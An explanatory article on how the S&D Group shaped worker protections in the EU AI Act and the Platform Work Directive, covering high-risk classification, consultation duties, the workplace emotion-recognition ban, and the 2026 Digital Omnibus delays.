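# The S&D Group and the protection of workers in the EU AI Act

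## Workplace AI in the 2021 proposal and Parliament's 2023 position

The S&D Group (Group of the Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats) is the centre-left group in the European Parliament, where members (MEPs) sit by political family rather than by country. It brings together social democratic and labour parties from across the European Union. When the EU wrote the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), its general law on artificial intelligence, the group wanted strict rules for AI that employers use to hire and manage people, a duty to involve workers' representatives before such AI comes into use, and a ban on systems that read workers' emotions.

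The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws of this kind. Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, each draft amendments. Negotiators from all three institutions then agree on a common text in meetings known as trilogues. The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council adopted its negotiating position in December 2022, and Parliament's vote on 14 June 2023 opened the way to the trilogue, as the National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023) explained. Parliament's text was therefore a starting position for negotiations and did not bind employers.

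### The Commission's draft

The draft sorted AI systems into four classes of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. It banned practices in the unacceptable class. Providers, the companies that develop or sell AI systems, could put high-risk systems on the market only if they met duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Annex III listed the uses that counted as high-risk, and its fourth point covered employment.

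That point covered software for recruiting people, for instance by screening applications or evaluating candidates in interviews. It also covered systems for deciding on promotion and dismissal, allocating tasks, and monitoring and evaluating how people perform and behave at work. The Commission explained in a recital that such systems could affect people's careers and livelihoods, repeat old patterns of discrimination and intrude on privacy. Recitals are the opening paragraphs of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but create no duties. Platform workers came under the same protection as employees. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), an official print, shows the Commission's wording in the left-hand column, beside Parliament's amendments. The Commission's text thus largely met the first of the S&D Group's three aims before MEPs amended it.

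The 2021 proposal gave workers no role. Its duties fell on providers and, more lightly, on "users", whom the final law calls deployers and who in a workplace are usually the employer. Users had to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs, but they did not have to consult anyone before using a system that scored their staff. Emotion recognition systems were subject to transparency rules, and the draft listed them by name as high-risk only when used by police and migration authorities. It did not prohibit employers from using them on staff.

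In *Artificial intelligence*, an article for Social Europe, Aida Ponce Del Castillo, a senior researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, argued that the Commission had framed the draft as product safety legislation, which left employment outside its legal reach. Product safety law closely regulates a product's maker but barely touches how buyers treat the people they use it on. She wrote that the draft mentioned employment only in Annex III, and that being listed there gave workers no specific protection. That last point is a little too strong, since rules on data quality or human oversight would have helped job applicants and staff indirectly, though without giving them a right to invoke.

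Ponce Del Castillo wanted employers to assess a system's risks before deploying it, and workers' representatives to help judge how serious the risks were and what to do about them. She also wanted a ban on intrusive surveillance that draws on workers' behaviour, biometrics and emotions. She doubted that protective amendments would be enough, because so much of the draft's scope would have to change, and presented separate rules for AI at work as the alternative. Valerio De Stefano, a labour law scholar, had reached a similar view within days of the proposal. He wrote in *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*, on a Wolters Kluwer blog, that high-risk status was appropriate for AI at work but far from sufficient.

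On 7 June 2021, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the umbrella body of Europe's national union federations, sent MEPs a letter, the *European Trade Union Confederation Assessment of the AI regulation* (2021). ETUC asked for every workplace AI system to be classified as high-risk, arguing that applications that look harmless can damage workers' privacy or health once an employer deploys them, alone or in combination. It also wanted an authorised third party to check employment systems before sale, and the regulation to include workers' existing rights to information, consultation and participation among its mandatory requirements.

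### Who carried the demands in Parliament

Members of the S&D Group took up the subject of AI and work before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In March 2021 four of its MEPs, Ibán García del Blanco, Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, Tiemo Wölken and Brando Benifei, announced a debate on "Valuing Labour in the age of AI", to discuss how AI could complement human work. EBX News' *S&D Group promotes debate* (2021) carried their statement, headlined with a warning that the rise of AI must not leave workers behind.

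Benifei, an Italian member, then became one of the file's two rapporteurs, the MEPs who draft Parliament's position and lead for it in the trilogue. The other was Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew Europe, so nothing in their joint report was the work of the S&D Group alone. Their first draft, of April 2022, already required deployers to tell people when a high-risk system was being used on them. AlgorithmWatch welcomed this in *A Milestone in the AI Act negotiations*. The following month, they presented a longer list of high-risk systems in committee, Agence Europe reported in *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as 'high risk'*.

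The internal market and civil liberties committees led Parliament's work on the AI Act. The environment, industry, transport, culture and legal affairs committees gave opinions, according to the European Parliament's committee minutes of June 2022. The employment committee did not, even though the law has a heading on hiring and managing people. Members of other committees therefore had to raise labour questions.

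Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022) counts more than 3,300 amendments tabled by MEPs in the lead committees by June 2022. Two German S&D members, Birgit Sippel and René Repasi, tabled number 325, which Parltrack lists in both *441 Amendments of Birgit SIPPEL related to 2021/0106(COD)* and *385 Amendments of René REPASI related to 2021/0106(COD)*. It is a recital stating that the AI Act leaves national labour law, the right to strike and collective bargaining untouched, and does not prevent the Commission from proposing a separate law for workers affected by AI. Parliament adopted it almost word for word a year later, but replaced the statement that the regulation "does not affect" the rights of employed persons with one that it complements those rights and should not undermine them.

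This is the strongest link between named S&D members and a workers' clause in the 2023 text, though the clause is in a recital. A separate law had also been suggested before June 2023. Parltrack records a March 2022 amendment in the industry committee that called on the EU to consider a directive on assessing the impact of AI at work.

### The duty to consult and the ban on reading emotions

The clause that mattered most to the unions became a new paragraph in the article on deployers' duties. Before putting a high-risk system into service or use at the workplace, a deployer had to consult workers' representatives "with a view to reaching an agreement" and inform the employees concerned that they would be subject to it. Informing and consulting are separate duties in EU law. An employer informs by announcing a plan and consults by exchanging views on it with workers' representatives. Under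 the agreement wording, the employer would also have had to look for terms both sides could accept. The representatives would not have had a veto, and the paragraph did not specify what would happen if the talks failed.

Consultation was to follow Directive 2002/14/EC, the EU's general law on informing and consulting employees. That directive lets member states choose whether to apply it to companies with at least 50 employees or to establishments with at least 20, so a small firm could plausibly have argued that the duty did not apply to it. The final law kept the duty to inform employees but dropped the duty to consult them.

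Parliament also added a fundamental rights impact assessment, which gave unions a second opportunity to be involved. Before first using a high-risk system, a deployer had to assess whom it would affect and what harm it might do, and could not use the system if it found no way to mitigate the risks. Except in small and medium-sized firms, the deployer also had to notify interested bodies, including the social partners (unions and employers' organisations), involve them as far as possible and allow six weeks for their replies. Parliament also stated in the articles themselves that member states could keep or adopt laws on employers' use of AI that were more favourable to workers, and could encourage or allow more favourable collective agreements.

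The Commission proposed transparency rules for emotion recognition, but Parliament wanted to prohibit the sale or use of AI systems to infer a person's emotions in law enforcement, border management, the workplace and education institutions. In the recitals, Parliament justified the ban mainly on scientific grounds, arguing that facial expressions, pulse and voice are not reliable signs of emotion, and that people express feelings differently across cultures and situations, with variation even in the same person. Parliament also widened the definition of an emotion recognition system to include thoughts and states of mind, and to cover groups as well as individuals. The workplace ban had no exceptions at this stage, whereas the final law allows medical and safety uses.

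European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, credited the bans on biometric surveillance and emotion recognition to years of work by 80 civil society groups in the Reclaim Your Face campaign. Its statement, *EU Parliament calls for ban of public facial recognition* (2023), which EUbusiness published, also described a late attempt by the centre-right European People's Party to overturn the committees' agreement on biometric surveillance.

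### The vote and the group's account of it

Parliament adopted the text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The S&D Group held about a fifth of the seats, so most of the votes in favour came from other groups.

The S&D Group published its own account the same day, *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*. It listed among the group's successes a rule that companies must involve trade unions, and seek an agreement with them, before starting to use AI at work. Benifei spoke of "the mandatory consultation of trade unions when introducing AI in the workplace". Parliament's text included a consultation clause, and Benifei's role makes it credible that the group helped secure it. But the clause was narrower than either statement, because it covered only high-risk systems and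 required employers to consult workers' representatives, who in many countries may be a works council rather than a union. The ETUC thanked "the progressive forces" in Parliament without naming a group.

In its statement, the S&D Group claimed less on emotion recognition than Parliament had adopted. It listed border management, law enforcement and education but not the workplace, which EDRi named the same day. The group introduced its list with "such as", so it may only have been giving examples. Still, the omission is notable because the statement emphasised protecting workers. The statement is therefore not evidence that the group won the workplace ban.

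### The dispute over "significant risk"

Under the Commission's draft, every system on the Annex III list was high-risk. Parliament added the condition that a listed system also had to pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. This change affected nearly everything else workers had gained, but the S&D statement did not mention it. Parliament also reworded the employment entries, broadening them in some respects and narrowing them in others.

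| Use at work | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Job advertising | Advertising vacancies | Placing targeted job advertisements |
| Decisions about a person's contract | Making decisions on promotion and termination | Making or materially influencing decisions on initiation, promotion and termination |
| Allocating tasks | All task allocation | Only allocation based on individual behaviour, personal traits or characteristics |
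| Monitoring and evaluating staff | Covered | Covered |
| Further condition | None | Significant risk of harm |

The words "materially influencing" were a gain for workers, since an employer could no longer avoid the high-risk rules by having a manager approve what the software recommended. But the change on task allocation reduced protection, because a program that assigns shifts by availability alone would no longer have been on the high-risk list.

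The provider made the first judgement on whether a risk was significant. If it thought the risk was not significant, it sent a reasoned notification, which could be a one-page summary, to the national supervisory authority. If the system was intended for use in two or more member states, the notification went to a new EU AI Office instead. The authority had three months to object. The provider could start selling before it received an answer, but risked a fine if it had misclassified the system.

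The duty to consult workers and the impact assessment also applied only to high-risk systems. A software vendor's one-page notification could therefore have released an employer from consulting its works council, without either of them having a say.

The ETUC had criticised the condition in *MEPs leave workers' rights loophole in AI Act* when the committees adopted their report in May, and did so again in *AI* after the plenary vote. It argued that a significant risk is virtually impossible to establish in advance, and that providers would admit to some risk for workers but call it insignificant, seeking out the most lenient national authority to do so. It also thought the condition went against the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty about harm is a reason to regulate.

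The case for the condition has to come from Parliament's recitals, which call for a "predictable and proportionate environment for low-risk industrial solutions". They also keep the Commission's reasoning that high-risk status should be limited to systems with a significant harmful impact, to restrict trade as little as possible. This makes some sense, because Annex III sorts systems by purpose, so a simple tool that filters out applications without a required licence falls into the same category as one that ranks candidates by personality. Parliament also defined significant risk more broadly than the ETUC's criticism suggests. Parliament considered severity, intensity, probability and duration, and a recital gives the example of a mild harm likely to affect a group of people over a long period. Constant monitoring in a warehouse could fit that description.

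The complaint about lenient authorities was weaker than the rest, because notifications for systems meant for several countries went to the AI Office. The ETUC was also wrong to say that the Commission's proposal only required manufacturers to rank their own technology. The Commission had given providers no such choice for the uses in Annex III, and Parliament introduced it. The unions were right on the main point, which was that providers had the most to gain from a low rating but rated their own systems first, and a product could be in use before anyone checked its rating. Isabelle Schömann, the ETUC's deputy general secretary, asked Parliament's negotiators to defend the consultation duty in the trilogue and to delete "significant risk", and called for a separate directive on AI at work whatever the outcome.

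## What the final AI Act gives workers, and from when

Parliament's negotiators secured neither of the things Schömann had asked for. The trilogue ended in December 2023 with a text that left out the duty to consult workers' representatives and kept a tighter version of the "significant risk" wording. Parliament approved this text in March 2024, and the AI Act entered into force on 1 August that year. Its parts apply from different dates, and in 2026 the EU postponed most of the rules on AI at work.

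### High-risk status and its exemptions

Point 4 of Annex III still covers AI used to recruit staff, to decide on the terms of a working relationship, promotion or dismissal, and to monitor and evaluate staff. It mostly follows Parliament's wording, including the narrower entry on task allocation.

Some listed systems can still escape high-risk status. Under Article 6(3), which appears on the European Commission's *Article 6* page of its online edition of the law, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Parliament had left providers to argue this in general terms. The final law allows the exemption only if the system does at least one of the following:

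- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- carries out a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. EU data protection law defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give performance at work as an example. This clause is the most useful part of Article 6 for employees, because software can hardly score or rank individual staff without profiling them.

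The AI Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish these guidelines, but it published a draft for consultation only in May. The draft interprets the exemptions narrowly. Under the draft, scoring or ranking applicants is more than a narrow procedural task. A vendor cannot make a system exempt just by adding a human reviewer, or by splitting it into harmless-looking modules whose combined output materially influences a decision about someone. A tool that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications chosen by a recruiter would be exempt, but one that works out the necessary qualifications itself would be high-risk.

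Providers still judge whether their own systems are high-risk, and they no longer have to notify an authority that could object. A provider records its reasoning, enters the system in a public EU database and hands over the record if an authority asks. industriAll Europe, the federation of unions in manufacturing, mining and energy, repeated the ETUC's objection that a "significant risk" is hard to establish in advance. This criticism fits Parliament's 2023 text better than the final one, which has the four conditions and the profiling rule. But no authority has to examine a provider's decision. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2025) point out in *AI at Work*, a briefing for the digital rights organisation CDT Europe, that most of the employer's duties do not apply if the provider fails to recognise a system as high-risk.

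### A duty to inform, but not to consult

Article 26(7) is what remains of the consultation clause. Before using a high-risk system at the workplace, an employer must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The article does not specify how far in advance the employer must do this or what else it must tell them. For the procedure, it refers to existing EU and national rules.

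The Act now mentions consultation only in Recital 92, which preserves employers' existing duties to inform and consult workers, including those under Directive 2002/14/EC, but adds no new duty to consult. industriAll Europe welcomed the duty to inform but regretted that consultation had been "relegated to a recital".

Whether an employer has to consult anyone therefore depends on older law, which Lazaro Cabrera and Maier describe as a patchwork. The EU's directive on safety and health at work requires consultation when an employer plans to introduce new technology, but only about the consequences for safety and health. Directive 2002/14/EC is broader and covers decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in how a company organises work. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier find it unclear whether national rules would treat the introduction of AI as such a change. A system that reorganises every shift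 would plausibly qualify, but a tool that scores people on unchanged tasks might not.

Individuals also have some rights. Under Article 26(11), an employer that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them. This also protects job applicants, who have no representatives in the company. Article 86 adds a right to a clear explanation of certain decisions based on the system's output. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier doubt that an explanation will always help, because many employers will struggle to understand the system themselves and because giving one does not oblige them to correct anything. Anyone can complain to the national market surveillance authority, but it has no duty to investigate or reply.

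Article 2(11) could help workers more than any of these rights. An EU regulation that harmonises market rules can prevent countries from adding stricter ones, but Article 2(11) allows stricter rules on employers' use of AI. According to the marked-up copy of the law in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), countries may keep or adopt laws that protect workers better, and may encourage or allow more favourable collective agreements. Parliament had asked for this in 2023. A national parliament could therefore restore the consultation duty or give works councils a veto, and the EU could also pass a further law. The clause changes nothing for workers in countries that don't use it.

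### The ban on reading emotions

The final Act kept more of Parliament's third change, the ban on emotion recognition, than of the others. Article 5(1)(f) bans selling or using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Parliament's text did not include these exceptions, and its ban also covered law enforcement and border management.

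The negotiators dropped Parliament's references to thoughts and states of mind from the definition of an emotion recognition system. The definition now covers systems that identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Software that judges an employee's mood from the wording of an email is therefore outside the ban. So are systems that detect physical states such as pain or fatigue. The Wolters Kluwer blog post *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* mentions a smart headband that reads brain waves and alerts workers who slip into microsleep. Stress is harder to place because it has physical and mental symptoms and the AI Act does not classify it.

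The Commission approved guidelines on the banned practices on 4 February 2025. They are not binding, but they show how the Commission reads the law. It interprets "workplace" broadly, to include virtual workplaces and everything from recruitment to dismissal, and it interprets the exceptions narrowly. An employer cannot rely on medical reasons to monitor staff generally for stress, burnout or depression. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud does not count. An employer with a real safety reason must still consider whether a less intrusive method would work. According to Wolters Kluwer, the safety exception might allow a construction or transport company to measure stress or attention to prevent accidents.

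The Commission also allows uses that the article does not mention. It allows emotion recognition in training if the results do not reach human resources staff and cannot affect the person's job or career. It also allows crowd control systems in public spaces, even if they detect the emotions of people working there, such as stadium staff. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier object to both. They note that an employer could require staff to undergo emotion recognition as training, and that an outside trainer could report back on who had taken part.

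### The group's claims about the outcome

In December 2023, the S&D Group's *S&Ds lead the way to world's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence* accurately listed the duty to inform workers' representatives among the priorities the group had secured. It did not mention that Parliament had lost the "mandatory consultation" Benifei had spoken of six months earlier.

The group also took credit for fundamental rights impact assessments, writing that "companies using high-risk AI systems will have to carry out an assessment". Parliament's text required this, but the final law does not require it of most companies. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the duty applies only to public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and deployers of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The Commission's *Recital 96* page gives education,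 healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples of public services. A private hospital that uses AI to rank its nurses would probably have to carry out an assessment, but an ordinary warehouse or supermarket would not. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier conclude that most private employers are exempt. Covered employers must notify the market surveillance authority of the results, but they do not have to involve unions, which Parliament had wanted to require.

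The December statement came out straight after the negotiations, so some imprecision is understandable. But Benifei made the same claim about "deployers" in general on the day of the final vote in March 2024, in a statement published in EU Reporter's *World's first-ever regulation on Artificial Intelligence becomes a reality*.

In that statement, he also thanked the S&D Group for the ban on emotion recognition at work. Benifei co-led Parliament's work, and the ban was in Parliament's text but not the Commission's, so the group can fairly claim some of the credit. Others had called for a ban before the group did. The EU's data protection authorities recommended a general prohibition in June 2021, as Wolters Kluwer notes, and civil society organisations did the same that November. Trilogues take place behind closed doors, so it is hard to tell who defended the ban in the final talks.

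Two days after the vote, Benifei told the news site Eunews that high-risk status for workplace AI, the ban on emotion recognition, and the information and involvement of social partners "were not in the original text" and resulted from parliamentary work (Baccini, 2024, *Benifei*). He was right about the ban and the duty to inform, but wrong about high-risk status, which the Commission had included in Annex III in 2021. "Involvement" also overstates what Article 26(7) requires.

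### A call centre as an example

Suppose a call centre buys software that infers its agents' moods from their voices and ranks their performance. Inferring their moods is already illegal, because the voice analysis uses biometric data, the agents are at work, and improving customer service does not fall under the exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban applies to both the vendor and the employer. They could not avoid it by calling the feature stress monitoring, because the Commission rejects general stress monitoring in its guidelines, or by relying on the training carve-out, because the results feed into a ranking.

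The ban would not apply if the software detected customers' emotions instead, but the employer would still have to prevent it from detecting the agents' emotions. Emotion recognition outside the ban is high-risk under a separate point of Annex III.

Without the mood scores, the call centre could lawfully rank its agents, for instance by how quickly they resolve complaints. This use is high-risk because the software evaluates people's performance. The software also profiles them, so the vendor cannot rely on an exemption, even if a team leader checks every ranking.

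Once the high-risk rules apply, the employer must inform the agents and their representatives before it starts using the software. If the ranking helps to decide bonuses or dismissals, the employer must also tell the agents concerned that it uses a high-risk system for this, and a dismissed agent could be entitled to an explanation. The AI Act does not require the employer to consult anyone. The employer has to assess the effect on fundamental rights only if it provides a public service, such as a health service's telephone line.

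### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025, as part of a wider effort to simplify EU digital law. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in May 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the rules on AI at work were due to apply.

| Rule | Original date | After the omnibus |
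|---|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI literacy of staff | 2 February 2025 | Still applies, but with weaker wording |
| High-risk rules for hiring and managing staff | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components in machinery | 2 August 2027 | Machinery law instead, by 2 August 2028 |

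The postponement covers the duty to inform workers as well as the technical requirements for vendors. The EU did not postpone the separate chapter containing the right to an explanation, but that right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, so workers probably cannot use it before December 2027.

Some workers could wait much longer. Under Article 111(2), the AI Act covers high-risk systems placed on the market before a cut-off date only if their design changes significantly after that date. The original law already had this exception, but the omnibus moved the cut-off to December 2027. The European Union also clarified in a recital that a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off can keep selling the same model under the exception. The call centre could therefore buy its ranking software in 2027, or an unchanged copy in 2029, and never have to give its agents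 the notice required by Article 26(7). Vendors update such software often, which may bring many systems under the rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, and the exception does not affect the ban on emotion recognition.

The EU softened the AI literacy obligation, another of the successes that the S&D Group listed in 2023. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. They now have to "take measures to support" the development of that understanding, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The EU justified the change by citing the burden on smaller companies.

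Another proposed change would have affected workers more. The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register systems that they exempt under Article 6(3), according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but reduced the information that providers have to enter.

The unions objected most to the change on machinery. industriAll Europe called the deal "a dangerous turning point" for industrial workers and blamed industry lobbying, the Commission, some governments and some political groups in Parliament, which it did not name. In an article for Social Europe, the ETUC described a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and does not brake, leaving no record of what went wrong. It warned that workers could be without AI-specific safeguards until August 2028, and that technical standards cannot fill the gap because they do not create legal rights.

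The ETUC somewhat overstates the gap. The high-risk rules for machinery had not yet started to apply. The omnibus postpones the rules for other products, such as lifts, to a date in 2028, and the Commission has to add equivalent requirements to machinery law by the same date. The forklift's brake would still count as a safety component, because the new definition still includes anything intended to prevent risks to people's health and safety.

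But the transfer leaves out the employer's duty to inform workers. The requirements the Commission must carry over concern how manufacturers design, document and monitor AI, and Article 26 no longer applies to AI that is high-risk only as a safety component in machinery. EDRi adds that AI in machines can also affect the pace of work, the allocation of tasks and the monitoring of staff, which machinery law was not designed to address. Software that evaluates the machine's operator could still be high-risk under Annex III, but a vendor might present it as a tool for efficiency or quality control.

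Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not comply with the rules in time. Technical standards and official guidance were late, and some countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce the law. Michael McNamara of Renew Europe, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release that the aim was to provide legal certainty while preserving the law's structure. The other, Arba Kokalari of the European People's Party, spoke of "pressing the pause button" and cutting red tape for entrepreneurs.

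This argument is reasonable for vendors, who would otherwise have had to build and test products without knowing which standards to meet. It is much weaker for Article 26(7), because an employer does not need a technical standard to tell its staff that software is ranking them. The EU could have kept the original date for that duty and postponed the rest.

Parliament approved the omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records 114 S&D members in favour, 4 against, 11 abstaining and 7 not voting. Most Greens also voted in favour, and the Left was the only political group to vote mainly against. The vote covered the whole package, including a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, so it does not show that each of the 114 supported the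 delay for workers. Even if all 114 had voted against the package, Parliament would still have approved it by 309 votes to 171.

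## The Platform Work Directive's rules on algorithmic management

In 2024 the EU adopted a duty to consult workers' representatives about automated management, but in a law separate from the AI Act and for a limited group of workers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers people who work through digital labour platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo. In 2021 the Commission estimated that there were more than 28 million of them and expected 43 million by 2025, according to the European Parliament's *Provisional deal on first EU-wide rules for platform workers*. The directive's third chapter regulates algorithmic management, the use of automated systems to monitor, assess or direct workers or to make decisions about them.

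The S&D Group can claim more credit for this law than for the AI Act. Parliament's rapporteur, the Italian MEP Elisabetta Gualmini, belonged to the group at the time and, unlike Benifei on the AI Act, did not share the post with a member of another group. She has since moved to the liberals (Martens-Preiss, 2026, *Elisabetta Gualmini MEP joins Renew Europe*). Gualmini said the directive would bring the first EU rules on algorithmic management at work. That description is fair if she meant rules written specifically for that purpose, although the AI Act deal two months earlier had already put software for managing staff on the high-risk list.

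### How the law passed

Most of the dispute was about employment status. Platforms usually treat couriers and drivers as self-employed, which leaves them without a minimum wage or sick pay even if the platform directs their work as an employer would. The Commission's proposal of 9 December 2021 would have presumed such people to be employees on the basis of EU-wide criteria, JD Supra explained. Negotiators reached a deal on 13 December 2023, but it collapsed nine days later, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

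A second deal, on 8 February 2024, dropped the common criteria. National law, collective agreements and case law would decide who is an employee, DW reported. Germany, France, Greece and Estonia still blocked it on 16 February, according to EUobserver's *EU deal on new gig-workers rules unlikely before June elections*. Estonia and Greece changed their minds on 11 March, leaving only France and Germany withholding support, Agence Europe reported. Parliament approved the directive in April by 554 votes to 56, with 24 abstentions, according to its *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2024). The Council adopted it on 14 October with only Germany abstaining, according to a blog post, Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026).

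The compromise kept a presumption of employment. If the facts indicate, under national law, that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the platform has to prove that the person is not an employee. How easily a courier can trigger the presumption will therefore vary from country to country.

The chapter on algorithms fared better than the rules on employment status. Belgium, which then chaired the Council, resumed negotiations in January 2024 with a new mandate largely based on the December deal, but returned to the governments' earlier position on employment status (Council of the EU, 2024). The ETUC (2024) said that the provisions on the role of unions, including in algorithmic management, "remain intact" despite calls to weaken them. The ETUC had campaigned for the directive, but the Council's paper is consistent with its account.

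The chapter on algorithmic management would matter even if all couriers were employees. In Social Europe's *Algorithmic management* (2024), Gerard Rinse Oosterwijk of the Foundation for European Progressive Studies described research on rapid grocery delivery, where riders and order pickers had zero-hours employment contracts. Some lost their jobs without any human involvement, usually because the app stopped scheduling them.

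### Which systems and people it covers

The directive defines a digital labour platform as one that provides a service at a customer's request and at least partly online. Organising paid work by individuals must be an essential part of the service, and the platform must use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. The definition excludes sites for renting flats or reselling goods. An ordinary warehouse or call centre would not normally meet it either, even if software closely controls the staff.

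The directive covers any electronic system, whether or not it uses AI, that supports the monitoring or evaluation of people's work, or that takes or supports decisions significantly affecting them, for instance on pay, working time or access to jobs. A simple rule that flags every courier with a rating below 4.5 would be covered, though it might not count as AI under the AI Act. The directive's duties also do not depend on a high-risk classification, so a platform must still meet them even if its software vendor decides that the product is not high-risk.

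Most of the chapter also protects people who are genuinely self-employed, because the EU based it partly on its power to regulate personal data.

| Articles | Subject | Self-employed people |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Data that platforms may not process | Covered |
| 8 | Views on the data protection assessment | Covered |
| 9 | Information about automated systems | Covered |
| 10 | Human oversight and human decisions | Covered |
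| 11 | Explanation and review | Covered, except "business users" |
| 12 | Health and safety | Not covered |
| 13–14 | Information and consultation on new systems | Not covered |

The exception in Article 11 for "business users" could be large. The term comes from a 2019 regulation on online platforms and broadly means people who offer goods or services to consumers through a platform as a business. That regulation has its own complaint rules, and a recital gives them priority. A self-employed driver might therefore have to rely on those rules instead of the directive's stronger ones.

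### The rights one by one

Article 7 prohibits platforms from using automated systems to process any personal data on a person's emotional or psychological state. Unlike the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition, it applies even when the data is not biometric, so a platform may not infer a courier's mood from the wording of chat messages or from how often the courier declines orders. Article 7 also has no medical or safety exception, so a platform that wanted to measure drivers' stress to prevent accidents would find that harder to justify than under the AI Act.

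The same article protects private conversations, including those with union representatives, and bans collecting data while someone is neither working nor offering to work. Platforms may not predict whether people will organise or strike, or infer characteristics such as health, ethnic origin, migration status or union membership. They may not identify people by searching a biometric database, but may check a courier's selfie against that courier's stored photo if data protection law allows it. These limits apply from the start of recruitment. Platforms cannot avoid them by asking for consent, because people who depend on a platform for income are often unable to refuse.

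Under Article 8, a platform must assess the risks its systems pose to personal data, ask the people affected and their representatives for their views, and give workers' representatives the finished assessment.

Article 9 requires much more disclosure than the AI Act's duty to inform workers. The platform must explain in writing what it monitors and why, which kinds of decisions its systems take or support, and which main parameters they use and how much weight each has. It must also disclose its grounds for suspending accounts or refusing payment. Workers get a concise version by their first working day and before changes that affect their working conditions, and can ask for the details at any time. Their representatives get the full version before the platform uses the system. People can also take their ratings with them to another platform, free of charge.

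As part of human oversight under Article 10, platforms must evaluate at least every two years how automated decisions affect people, and must involve workers' representatives. The staff in charge must have the training and authority to override the system, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, the platform must take the steps needed to prevent it from happening again, which can include changing or abandoning the system. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or make any other decision that causes equivalent harm.

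Article 11 gives people a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and to a contact person they can discuss it with. For the most serious decisions, they also receive written reasons and can request a review.

On health and safety, Article 12 requires platforms to assess whether their systems could cause accidents or mental or physical strain, and to take preventive measures. They may not use the systems in a way that puts undue pressure on workers. This could matter for delivery apps that set tight delivery times, since a rider may be unable to meet them without breaking traffic rules. Platforms must also provide a way to report violence and harassment.

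Article 13 of the directive contains the consultation duty that Parliament lost in the AI Act. A platform must inform and consult workers' representatives before it takes decisions likely to introduce automated systems or substantially change their use. The representatives may bring in an expert of their choice if they need one to understand the system. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must pay for the expert, provided the costs are proportionate.

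*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna, which found that Deliveroo's former system in Italy unlawfully reduced workers' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike. Representatives could look for penalties like this in a system's parameters. If they had seen Deliveroo's parameters in advance, they could have objected before anyone lost a shift.

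Article 13 gives workers' representatives no veto, and it follows Directive 2002/14/EC, whose size thresholds might exempt small platforms. Where workers have no representatives, Article 14 only requires the platform to inform them directly. Article 15 lets representatives of the self-employed use some of the information and review rights to protect personal data, but not the right to consultation. Couriers whom national law treats as self-employed therefore cannot use the right that unions wanted most, so the weak compromise on employment status also affects the algorithm chapter.

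### A courier's suspended account

Suppose customers' ratings of a food courier fall from 4.8 to 4.4, and the platform's software recommends suspending any account below 4.5. In a country that has fully carried out the directive, the platform would have to proceed as follows:

1. By the courier's first working day, it must have disclosed that it uses customer ratings, how much they count and that a low rating can lead to suspension.
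2. A human must take the decision. The platform cannot avoid this by leaving the account open and cutting off orders, because the directive treats that as a restriction too.
3. The courier must receive written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect, and must be able to discuss them with a competent contact person.
4. If the courier, or a representative acting for the courier, asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a precise and reasoned written reply.
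5. If the suspension infringed the courier's rights, for instance because the ratings reflected discrimination, the platform must reverse it or, where that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. It must also act to prevent similar decisions.

The courier can go to court as well, and the court can order the platform to disclose evidence, including confidential information about the software.

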